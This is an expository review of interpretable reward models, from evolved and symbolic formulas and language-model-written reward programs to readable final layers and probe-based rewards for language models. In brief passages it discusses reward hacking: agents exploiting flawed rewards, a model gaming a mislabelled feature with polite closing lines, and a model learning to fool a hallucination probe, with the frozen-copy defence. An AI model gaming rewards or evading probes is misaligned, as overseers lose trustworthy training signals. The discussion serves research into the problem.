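A weighted sum of four features has 15 symbols, 7 of which are operations, so its predicted readability is 79.1 − 3 − 3.5 = 72.6. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three symbols, but two are non-arithmetic and one is nested in the other, so its predicted readability is 66.2. The PixelCopter formula contains a similar expression, tan(cos(distance to next block)). The readability model explains only about half of the variation in the survey answers, and the survey didn't include conditions or maximums.

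Virgolin and colleagues then ran two evolutionary searches for formulas that fit 13 data sets. One search favoured short formulas and the other favoured formulas with high predicted readability. On nine data sets, the most accurate formulas from the second search fitted new data significantly better than those from the first. They were often longer, but used fewer non-arithmetic operations. A search for reward formulas could also favour predicted readability. Limiting length alone may reduce accuracy without making the reward easy to read.

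### Formulas from people's reward sketches

*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an undated manuscript by Mehta and Tegmark, came closer to a fair comparison with a network. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Four people watched recordings of a simulated robot arm and sketched how the reward should rise and fall over time. They labelled fewer than 10% of the moments, and the software filled in the rest with straight lines.

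The researchers fitted both a neural network and a formula to the same labels. They found the formula with AI Feynman, which first fits a neural network and then looks for patterns that let it merge inputs. For example, it can merge two positions if the reward depends only on the difference between them. AI Feynman produces a list of formulas that trade accuracy against complexity, and a person picks one of the three most accurate.

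With a small set of good recordings, agents trained with the formula and the network performed similarly on a reaching task, but the formula's agents did better at pushing a block and sliding a puck. The formula still beat the network on pushing and sliding with more and noisier recordings. With all the recordings, including those of hopeless early attempts, agents learned nothing useful from either reward. The results are averages over only five runs, and the person's choice of formula gave the formula some advantage. Even so, this is better evidence than the curiosity comparison that a formula need not be worse than a network.

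For sliding, the small data set produced the ordinary distance between the puck and the goal, which anyone can read. For pushing, it produced

reward = −|y gap| + sin(1 / cos(x gap + block height + goal height))

where the gaps are the block's position minus the goal's. The first term is clear and the second looks like nonsense. But the block and the goal both lie on a table at a height of about 0.42, so if the inputs were the simulator's raw coordinates, the heights add up to about 0.85. The second term is then highest when the x gap is 0.03, and slightly lower 0.2 to either side. It is a weak and obscure way to reward a small x gap. At an x gap of about 0.72, the cosine passes through zero and the reward swings rapidly between −1 and 1.

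The larger data set for sliding produced a formula that is easier to misread:

reward = −23 × ((x gap + height gap) × y gap)²

Mehta and Tegmark take this as a sign that the labellers cared most about the y direction. However, the height gap is zero while the puck is on the table, so the formula treats x and y identically. It also gives the maximum reward of 0 whenever the x or y gap is zero, however far the puck is from the goal in the other direction. Agents trained on this formula did better than those trained on the network but worse than those trained on the true reward.

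### Formulas from demonstrations

A reward formula can also be built without evolutionary search or labels, by using an expert's demonstrations to select polynomial terms. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) kept the terms whose totals best tracked how typical each demonstration was of the expert, then adjusted their weights until an agent trained on the reward behaved like the expert.

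They compared the formulas with two methods, AIRL and GAIL, that train a neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and use its output as the reward. Those networks had 609 parameters. The table shows average true returns.

| Task | Terms in formula | Formula | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 2,186 | 6,806 |
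| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 872 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 628 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | −1,189 | −389 | 1,970 |

The formulas outperformed the networks on all four tasks, but the networks seem to have trained badly. On Ant, a weighted sum of the raw measurements scored 1,681. A network can express something very close to a weighted sum, so its negative score on that task is a sign that it failed to learn. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that the neural methods needed more data.

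Their HalfCheetah formula is partly readable. One term is 1.59 times forward speed, and when the researchers doubled the weights of all the terms containing that speed, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17. Halving the weights lowered it to 0.09. But five other terms multiply forward speed by other measurements, so the reward for running faster depends on the robot's posture and movement. Another term multiplies the square of one measurement by a different measurement, and it is hard to say what behaviour that encourages.

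No one appears to have published the corresponding test with pairwise preferences. Evolutionary search suits it well because the search needs only a score for each candidate, and the Bradley-Terry loss could provide one without training an agent. With 1,000 comparisons of 20-step clips, scoring a formula would mean evaluating it 40,000 times, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A neural network could learn from the same comparisons and inputs, and new agents could then train on each of the two rewards.

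## Reward programs written by language models

A language model can read a description of a task and write a reward program that uses sensible quantities from the start. It doesn't have to change formulas at random, as an evolutionary search does, or need someone to name the features first, as a linear reward does. The best-known method is Eureka, from 2023. It gives a language model the simulator's source code, trains an agent on each program the model writes, and asks the model to improve the best one. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

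Eureka picks the best program by the true score of the agent trained with it, so it works only where someone can already measure success. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) replaced the score with comparisons in their method, In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), and tested it against neural reward models that also learn from comparisons.

### Six programs at a time

Each round of ICPL has four steps:

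1. The language model reads the task description and code from the simulator, and writes six reward programs. It rewrites any that don't run.
2. A separate agent trains on each program.
3. A person, or an oracle, watches a video of each trained agent and picks the best and the worst.
4. The language model receives the two programs behind those videos and learns which was better. It also sees how the value of each term changed during training, and how earlier winners differed from one another. It then writes six new programs based on the better one.

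In each round, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. The person then picks the best of the five winners, which takes four more comparisons, for a total of 49.

This loop doesn't fit programs to people's answers, so the language model can write a program that contradicts an earlier comparison. Yu and colleagues don't report preference accuracy. But people judge agents that have already optimised the reward, so they can see many of the reward's flaws that an agent exploits. The robot that carried its spoon behind the person's head would have lost such a comparison, even though its reward model had high preference accuracy. Neural reward models could be selected the same way, so this advantage doesn't depend on writing the reward as code.

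### Forty-nine comparisons against 15,000

All three baselines train a neural reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. PrefPPO's agent learns only from its latest experience. PEBBLE also reuses old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds unlabelled pairs and uses the reward model's prediction as the label when the prediction's confidence is high enough.

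Yu and colleagues used nine tasks from the robot simulator IsaacGym. The agent balances a pole in one task and a ball in another. In the others, a quadcopter hovers at a point, a robot dog called Anymal follows commands, an "ant" and a humanoid run as fast as they can, an arm opens a cabinet, and two kinds of robot hand turn an object through a series of target orientations. An oracle made all the comparisons. Higher scores are better.

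| Task | PrefPPO, 49 | PEBBLE, 49 | SURF, 49 | PrefPPO, 15,000 | PEBBLE, 15,000 | SURF, 15,000 | ICPL, 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| BallBalance | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| Quadcopter | −1.07 | −1.19 | −1.20 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Anymal | −1.86 | −1.34 | −1.35 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.76 | −0.01 |
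| Ant | 0.74 | 5.99 | 0.87 | 4.63 | 8.54 | 7.86 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 3.67 | 2.41 | 1.32 | 6.16 | 3.53 | 9.23 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 13.23 |
| AllegroHand | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 25.03 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than neural methods. The figure fits their tests with 1,500 comparisons, about 31 times the 49 that ICPL used. On the seven harder tasks, no neural method matched ICPL even with 15,000, so the experiment doesn't show how many would be enough. On ShadowHand, PEBBLE scored 0.26 with 49 comparisons and 0.25 with 15,000, so something other than a lack of feedback limited its score.

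### Where the lead comes from

Much of ICPL's lead comes from what the language model knew before it received any feedback. In one test, the model wrote 30 programs without revising them, and the researchers took the best result. On AllegroHand, this scored 23.88, closing 95% of the gap between the best neural method given 15,000 comparisons and ICPL. It closed about 70% of the gap on ShadowHand and Humanoid, and 23% on Ant. Someone without a true score would still need 29 comparisons to pick the best of the 30 programs.

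The language model was given the simulator's code, including its variable names, and had some prior information about how bodies move, while the neural reward models started with random weights and as many as 211 unnamed measurements. The simulator's reward code is also public, so it may have been in the language model's training data. Yu and colleagues argue that the model wasn't just reproducing a memorized answer, because its programs improved with feedback. That is reasonable, but a partly memorized reward could also improve with feedback.

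ICPL also had many more chances to succeed. Each of its scores is the best of 150 agents, from six programs in each of five rounds, across five repeats of the experiment. Each neural score is the best of five. If all agents' scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of five about 1.2. This could explain part of the lead on Ant, but it could hardly explain a score of 25.03 against 0.28. Despite its extra agents, ICPL didn't need more computing time than PEBBLE. On Humanoid, ICPL took 16.4 hours, and PEBBLE took 16.6 with 1,500 comparisons.

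Changes made to fit these tasks may also have hurt the neural methods' performance. Because attempts varied in length, the researchers trained the reward models on whole attempts instead of short clips, which makes it harder for the models to learn which moments mattered. They also left out the part of SURF that creates extra training data by altering clips.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, measured how much performance depends on keeping the best of several runs. They ran Eureka and their own method, LEARN-Opt, ten times each on five tasks, using a small, cheap language model. On average across runs, both methods did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task, but LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on three of the five.

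Good programs are not just lucky agents, though. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, trained five new agents on each winning program and reported the average. Their method stores every program and its training results in a search tree. It repeatedly picks a program that has done well or that it has rarely tried to improve, and asks the language model for a particular kind of change, such as adjusting the weights, combining it with another program or trying a different structure. These are some of the results with GPT-4o and 80 programs per search:

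| Task | Human-written reward | Eureka | RF-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 6.75 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid | 5.89 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ShadowHand | 8.56 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| AllegroHand | 11.41 | 22.55 | 24.04 |

With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Eureka's average on FrankaCabinet fell from 0.52 to 0.01, while RF-Agent's fell from 0.79 to 0.35. Finding a good program therefore depends on both the language model and the search method. The true score guided these searches, so the results are not evidence about learning from preferences. On harder tasks with two robot hands, each search tried up to 512 programs, and Gao and colleagues list the large amount of training required as a limitation.

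The ICPL results therefore show that readable rewards can outperform networks in practice, but not that code fits preferences better than a network with the same information. The fair test suggested for evolved formulas would also work here if the network were first trained to imitate the language model's initial program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) controls for resources in its comparison of two ways of revising code by giving both the same language model, number of calls and training budget.

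A reward program can also combine the two ways of learning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an extension of Eureka in which the language model writes the program and a Bradley-Terry loss adjusts its weights to fit preferences. The program stays readable, but its weights come from data, as a neural network's do. Other programs written by the language model supply the preferences.

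### People in place of the oracle

Yu and colleagues also had volunteers choose the videos on five of the tasks. The best agents scored 11.14 on Ant when volunteers chose, compared with 12.04 when the oracle chose and 9.35 for unrevised programs. On Humanoid, they scored 8.39 with volunteers, 9.23 with the oracle and 8.31 for unrevised programs. One volunteer picked a humanoid that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94, because the two were running in slightly different directions and it was hard to tell which was faster.

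The volunteers' results were better than those of the unrevised programs on all five tasks, but only slightly on Humanoid and AllegroHand. Some of the improvement may be due to a newer language model, because the volunteers worked with GPT-4o and the unrevised programs came from GPT-4. The volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds, and an experiment took two to three days.

The last task was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", for which nobody had a formula. Most agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got them off the ground but looked odd. In the first round, a volunteer rejected this and chose an agent that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth round, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Seventeen of 20 other people preferred this jump to the best result from 180 unrevised programs.

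The vote compared only two videos, so it doesn't show how often the method would succeed, and no neural reward model was tested. It is still useful evidence because a short program led to behaviour that people could recognise but had not been able to specify, which oracle experiments can't test.

### Ranking programs without training agents

Training an agent on every program is the most expensive part of these methods. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, avoid it in a setting where the agent can't practise at all and has to learn from recorded attempts. One of the recordings serves as an expert example. A good reward should give the expert a higher return than the other recordings, and also a higher return than copies of the expert's attempt with random noise added. Each program's score is the average of two shares:

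score = ½ × (share of other recordings below the expert + share of noisy copies below the expert)

A program that ranks the expert above 90% of the recordings and 98% of the noisy copies scores 0.94. The language model writes five programs, compares the best with the worst, and uses the comparison to write five more. The highest-scoring program then supplies rewards for all the recordings.

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on nine sets of recordings of simulated robots learning to walk, run or hop. Agents trained on PROF's reward programs scored a total of 724.8 over the nine sets, compared with 692.4 for agents trained on the true reward and 588.5 for ORIL, which learns a reward by contrasting the expert's recordings with the others. More than half of PROF's lead over ORIL came from one set, on which PROF scored 108.3 and ORIL 29.7. ORIL did slightly better than PROF on three of the nine sets.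 A simple method that rewards steps for being close to the expert's steps scored 713.3, nearly as much as PROF.

This comparison is fairer than the ICPL one in some ways, because Sun and colleagues ran their program search only once and averaged the scores of five agents. But the language model again had a description of what every measurement meant, and ORIL did not.

Results declined after one round of revision on the walking and running tasks, and after two rounds on a set of maze tasks. A program can keep improving on PROF's score without getting closer to the true reward, just as an agent can exploit a flawed reward.

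### What the code alone misses

CoRe adds a neural reward based on images to a coded reward, which makes it possible to estimate how much the code leaves out. Ni and colleagues trained agents on each reward separately and on both together. The first column below shows the average success rate on seven tasks with rigid objects, such as hammering a nail. The other three tasks involve soft materials, and higher scores are better.

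| Reward | Rigid objects | Fold cloth | Straighten rope | Carry water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, before revision | 53% | −0.68 | 15.8 | −88.1 |
| Code, after four revisions | 83% | −0.32 | 18.6 | −35.8 |
| Network alone | 59% | −0.14 | 19.0 | −33.2 |
| Code and network | 99% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 |
| Human-written reward | 99% | −0.08 | 18.1 | −18.3 |

On the rigid objects, the code alone was 16 points below the combination, but the search had missed a good program. The human-written reward is also code, and it reached 99% without a network, so the gap doesn't show that some of what matters in these tasks can't be written as code. The search also missed a good program for the cloth and the water, where the human-written reward did better than the combination. The rope was the only case where the network seemed to add something that neither program had captured.

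Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.4 did not close the gap on the hammer task. It raised the code's success rate only from 54.0% to 54.7%, at nine times the cost. The bigger problem may be the vision-language model whose preferences decide which program CoRe keeps. On average, it picked the better video 51.5% of the time, picked the worse one 15.0% of the time and otherwise gave no preference. With such labels, CoRe may reject a good program and keep a worse one.

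### Variables that a camera does not supply

The programs in all these studies use quantities that the simulator provides exactly, such as an object's position. *RDA* (2026) notes that reward code in simulators conventionally relies on such privileged information. A camera, by contrast, provides only pixels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a study that compared reward code with rewards based on how closely an image matches a description of the goal. The code agreed better with the true objective, but it needed a useful list of objects and properties.

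A program can reward only what it can compute from the variables it receives. CoRe's program for folding cloth receives only the positions of the four corners, so it can't penalise a crease in the middle. The neural part receives an image of the whole cloth, which may be why it did much better on this task. LEARN-Opt needs only a written description of the variables, not the simulator's code, but something still has to measure them.

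An agent needs the reward only during training, so one solution is to train it in a simulator and then move it to a real robot. Ni and colleagues did this with a robot arm, which succeeded at hammering in 80% of 20 attempts, compared with 90% in simulation. They still had to put printed markers on the objects, because the policy itself needed their positions as input. An agent trained on a real robot would also need similar measurements for its reward program.

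*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a network to predict the output of existing reward functions from images. The agent can then train without exact positions, but people can't read the learned reward.

Sometimes the person lacks information that the program has. The program could read the robot dog's randomly changing commands directly, but viewers couldn't tell from a video whether the dog was obeying them, so Yu and colleagues left the dog out of their human trials.

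### Reading the programs

Some of these programs are very easy to read. One that Ni and colleagues print, for sweeping a cube into a hole, amounts to

reward = exp(−2 × distance from cube to hole) + exp(−distance from hand to cube) − 1

A reader can check that the agent earns more reward by finishing the task. It gets 0.67 per step with its hand on the cube and the cube 0.2 from the hole, and 0.82 per step with the cube in the hole and its hand 0.2 away.

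The programs also stayed short as the language model revised them. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments with the running humanoid, the program had three terms for four rounds and gained a fourth term in the last round. Most of the changes were to weights, such as raising the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.8, and were easy to follow.

But a short program with clear names can still mislead. In the human trial on the same task, the program that the volunteer chose in the first round includes this term:

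−0.01 × exp(−total force)

The exponential penalises the agent most when there is no force, although the code labels it a "force penalty" and Yu and colleagues write that it penalises excessive force. It is 1 with no force, so the agent loses 0.01, and falls close to 0 as force increases, so the agent loses almost nothing. The terms for extreme joint angles and large actions have the same mistake. The effect was tiny, because running at a speed of 3 earns about 19, but the mistake remained through all five rounds. The language model also doubled the weights on these terms, with a comment that this would give them more impact.

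In the second round, the language model also divided the joint angles by 0.1 before taking the exponential, to make the term "more significant". If the angles add up to 2, this shrinks the exponential from 0.14 to about 0.000000002. The term still looked like part of the reward but had almost no effect.

The jumping program has a similar problem. In the fifth round it was

reward = exp(rise / 0.04) + exp(−sideways movement / 0.05) + exp(−contact force / 0.5) + exp(−joint angle / 0.02)

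where "rise" is how far the torso has moved up since the last step, and "joint angle" is an average over the knees and ankles. A comment in the code describes the last term as encouraging movement from the neutral position, but the term is largest when those joints stay in that position. The humanoid bent its legs anyway, probably because it had to in order to jump. Someone who read the program correctly might have predicted a stiff-legged hop.

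A little arithmetic is enough to find these mistakes, and testing whether the reward falls as the force increases would catch the first one. But readers who trust the names and comments may miss such mistakes, as the researchers apparently did.

Longer searches could also produce longer programs. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, in which two robot hands swing a cup, successive revisions added rewards for the distance to the handle, then steady rotation, then steady movement. The search selected programs mainly by how well their agents performed, which did little to remove terms that did no harm. A search over programs could penalize each extra term, as the aircraft method penalized each extra leaf.

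## Readable final layers in reward models for language models

Developers mainly use reward models today to train language models, where the input is text. No instrument measures how helpful or honest an answer is the way an altimeter measures an aircraft's altitude, so a large neural network has to process the text first. Researchers who want a readable reward model usually settle for making its last step readable.

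To build an ordinary reward model for text, engineers replace a language model's output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that gives a single score. They then train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The new layer computes a weighted sum, which in Meta's language model Llama-3 8B combines 4,096 numbers. Nobody knows what those numbers mean, so their weights are as uninformative as those on Bayesian REX's 64 unnamed features.

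A readable final layer is still a weighted sum, but each input is meant to be a concept that people can name. The concepts can be qualities that researchers choose in advance, such as honesty, or patterns that an algorithm finds inside the network and people name afterwards.

### Nineteen named qualities

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced an early and influential example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They kept the weights of an ordinary Llama-3 8B reward model fixed and added a layer on top that predicts 19 ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. They trained the layer on about 585,000 rated examples from eight data sets.

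One set of weights would not suit every prompt, because safety matters more for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. A second network, the gate, therefore uses the prompt to set 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Most ratings rise with an answer's length, so Wang and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating. They choose the multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference data set.

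The gate gives two answers to the same prompt the same weights, so a single comparison is easy to explain. Suppose the gate puts 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness. If answer A is 0.2 better on safety and answer B is 0.3 better on helpfulness, A wins by 0.14 − 0.09 = 0.05. But the gate may give the next prompt quite different weights, and it has about 6 million weights of its own.

The table gives preference accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. The ordinary model is the Llama-3 8B reward model that ArmoRM builds on.

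| Category | Ordinary model | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Difficult chat | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| Older test sets | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Overall | 83.6% | 89.0% |

Adding the readable layer seems to have made the model more accurate, but the gain may have little to do with the named qualities. ArmoRM's new layers learned from a great deal of extra data, including 80,000 pairs from a mathematical reasoning data set, and reasoning is one of the two categories that improved most. Wang and colleagues did not train an ordinary output layer on the same data for comparison. They also did not train a language model on ArmoRM's scores.

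The names of the ratings can be ambiguous. "Helpfulness" appears twice among the 19, once judged by 200 American annotators and once by GPT-4 under different instructions, so Wang and colleagues kept the two separate.

### Ten concepts and a built-in answer

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) criticised ArmoRM because its concepts were repetitive, its labels were uneven and its concept scores had not been tested for correctness. The paper's own model is a *concept bottleneck*, which predicts a set of concepts and bases its decision on those alone. It uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, coherence and safety. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better on each concept.

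An older language model, LLaMA-2 7B, turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. One small network converts these into concept scores, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and another uses the prompt to set each score's weight, as in ArmoRM. The data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each.

Laguna and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the cost of labelling ten concepts for every pair. Their method requests the labels that should reduce the model's uncertainty the most. Over five runs, the model learned to predict the concepts faster than it did with randomly chosen labels, but its preference accuracy was about the same.

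That result compares two ways of choosing labels. The study includes no black-box reward model, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, the bottleneck loses. Laguna and colleagues also calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten judgements. This guaranteed that an accurate readable model existed, as in the aircraft experiments, so the study doesn't test whether ten concepts can capture what people prefer.

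A concept layer can also pass on information that its concept names don't cover, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose two answers are equally coherent, but the network scores them 0.81 and 0.84 for coherence because the second is longer. If people tend to prefer longer answers, training on their preferences can widen this gap, because a wider gap predicts those preferences better. The model then partly rewards length, but a reader sees only a weight on coherence. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, since continuous concept scores improve accuracy but can carry more hidden information. High accuracy may therefore come from good concepts or from leakage.

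### A sparse autoencoder in the middle

The third design needs no concept labels. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that converts the internal numbers of a larger network into a much longer list of features and can approximately rebuild the original numbers from that list. For any one text, almost all the features are zero. Because so few are active, each often responds to one recognisable theme that someone can try to name.

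Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million passages of web text. For the 8B model it has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
2. They removed all the layers above the middle and added a weighted sum of the features as the output.
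3. They trained the weights of that sum, along with the remaining layers of the language model, on 80,000 preference pairs. The autoencoder itself stayed fixed.

GPT-4o then read passages that activated each feature and wrote a short description of it. For example, a feature described as "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one described as "calculations and programming" has a positive weight.

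Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. The ordinary model in the table comes from Skywork, which also developed SARM's training data, and uses a full 8B language model, while SARM keeps only about half of one.

| Category | Skywork's ordinary model | SARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 69.7 | 68.5 |
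| Following precise instructions | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| Maths | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 91.3 |
| Focus | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Ties | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Overall | 71.8 | 73.6 |

SARM also scored higher than every other model in the comparison, including one with 70 billion weights, while ArmoRM scored 66.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability did not reduce quality. The scores support this conclusion for preference accuracy, but more than two-thirds of SARM's lead over the Skywork model comes from the Ties category, which covers questions with several equally good answers. Across the other five categories, its average lead is 0.7 points. The Skywork figures come from a public leaderboard, so differences in training may explain a gap of that size. Zhang and colleagues call the result "superior alignment performance", but they did not train a language model on SARM's scores.

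Zhang and colleagues did test whether the features themselves helped, by replacing the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size. The overall score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, so starting from meaningful features was useful. But 68.4 is still higher than ArmoRM's score, even though the random features began with no meaning. The network evidently learned to send useful information through them during training. The real autoencoder's features may also have changed, because the layers that feed it were retrained too. A feature that tracked one theme in the original network may track something else after training.

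### Labels that don't quite fit

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the features match human concepts. In one of their examples, a feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of the three passages printed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite closing lines as well as to ethics, a language model could raise its score by ending every answer with one.

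Another sentence, about making code reusable, appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) illustrate a feature called "profanity" with one passage about a robot that swears a lot and another about someone who has decided to stop cussing. The feature seems to detect swearing as a topic, whether or not the text is offensive.

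The readable layer still has practical value. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores barely changed. An engineer could not make such a targeted change to 4,096 unnamed weights. The experiment shows that the feature affects the right answers in the benchmark, but a language model trained on the edited score might produce text that activates the feature in other ways.

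### The same network with and without sparse features

A fairer comparison would change only the features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, came close to this with the 9-billion-weight version of Google's language model Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 128 features more often active in preferred answers and 128 more often active in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in Gemma's internal numbers. Their reward model measures how far an answer lies along each of the 256 directions and feeds the results to a small neural network. The comparison model feeds all the internal numbers to a network instead.

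Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to help train Gemma. They had Gemma write a good and a bad answer to each question, discarded the pairs that the reward model ranked the other way round, and trained Gemma on the rest. For the two safety data sets, the last three rows of the table show how often the trained Gemma gave the better answer a higher probability. For TruthfulQA, they show its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

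| Measure | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference accuracy, sparse directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Preference accuracy, all internal numbers | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Trained Gemma, sparse directions | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained Gemma, all internal numbers | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Trained Gemma, no reward model | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |

The sparse directions lost almost no preference accuracy, and the resulting language model scored slightly higher on all three data sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sparse directions are more stable on text unlike the reward model's training data. The advantage is small relative to sampling error, since a score near 80% on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Training also never optimised Gemma directly against the reward model's score, so Gemma had little opportunity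 to exploit the reward model's errors.

Random directions did nearly as well as the chosen ones, with preference accuracies of 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. The network's internal numbers contain so much information about the answers that even random directions preserve most of it. A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful. The final step isn't fully readable here either, because a neural network with 512 hidden units combines the 256 measurements.

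### What it costs to name everything

Accuracy falls when the layer is small enough for a person to read all of it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to describe seven human preference datasets. For each dataset, they found 32 features that describe how two answers differ, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model named the features, which include "uses emojis" and "refuses user's request". A weighted sum of the features then predicted which answer people chose.

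Movva and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The 32 readable features averaged 0.672, while a black-box reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.766. The readable features achieved about two-thirds of the black box's improvement over guessing.

The 32 features summarise a general-purpose numerical description of each answer. The full description would have scored about 0.705, which suggests that reducing it to 32 features accounts for roughly a third of that loss. The rest probably arises because the black box could adjust its whole network to the preference data. SARM's retrained layers have the same advantage, which may help to explain why it did so well.

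On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and users often voted for toxic content instead. The short list showed this pattern, which an accuracy score would not have shown. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance.

Movva and colleagues also checked each feature's description by having a second language model apply it to 300 new pairs. They discarded any feature whose activity did not correlate significantly with that model's judgments. This removes descriptions that are plainly wrong, but a description can pass and still miss much of what activates the feature. The researchers call the descriptions a starting point for looking at examples.

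### A model's own features as the reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B directly on a signal from inside a network to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a language model presents as fact, in its long answers. Checking every claim with a web search is slow and expensive, so they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample. They used its verdicts to train *probes*, small networks that predict a verdict from Gemma's internal numbers.

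Two of the probes find claims that are probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each one. Two other probes estimate whether a retraction or correction succeeded. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings of clarity and relevance.

The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. That figure includes choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections for each suspect claim, and it has three parts:

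- 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

With the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31%. Much of the gain therefore came from the monitoring.

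Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with asking Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When they used each method to choose among 256 attempts by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's grades. Calculating the probe rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

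Unlike the ArmoRM and SARM results, these figures measure the behaviour of a trained language model. They don't show whether a readable reward model performs worse than an ordinary one, because the study didn't include an ordinary one trained on the same verdicts. Gemini also judged the final answers, so any systematic mistakes in its verdicts could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked many verdicts by hand. The probes are readable only in a limited sense, because each has a clear purpose but combines numbers from across the text in ways that are hard to follow.

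Training on a probe could also teach a model to fool it. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could influence the reward only through what it wrote. They found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, but say it might with longer training.

### Reading the last step and reading the whole

A component's contribution to the final sum may reveal little about what determined the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined 64 components of ArmoRM and of Skywork's ordinary reward model. It measured how much each component added directly to the score, then replaced the component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer to see how much the score changed. The two measures did not agree, with an average correlation of −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one pair of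 answers, the last three layers added most to the Skywork model's score, but replacing activity in the first two layers changed it most.

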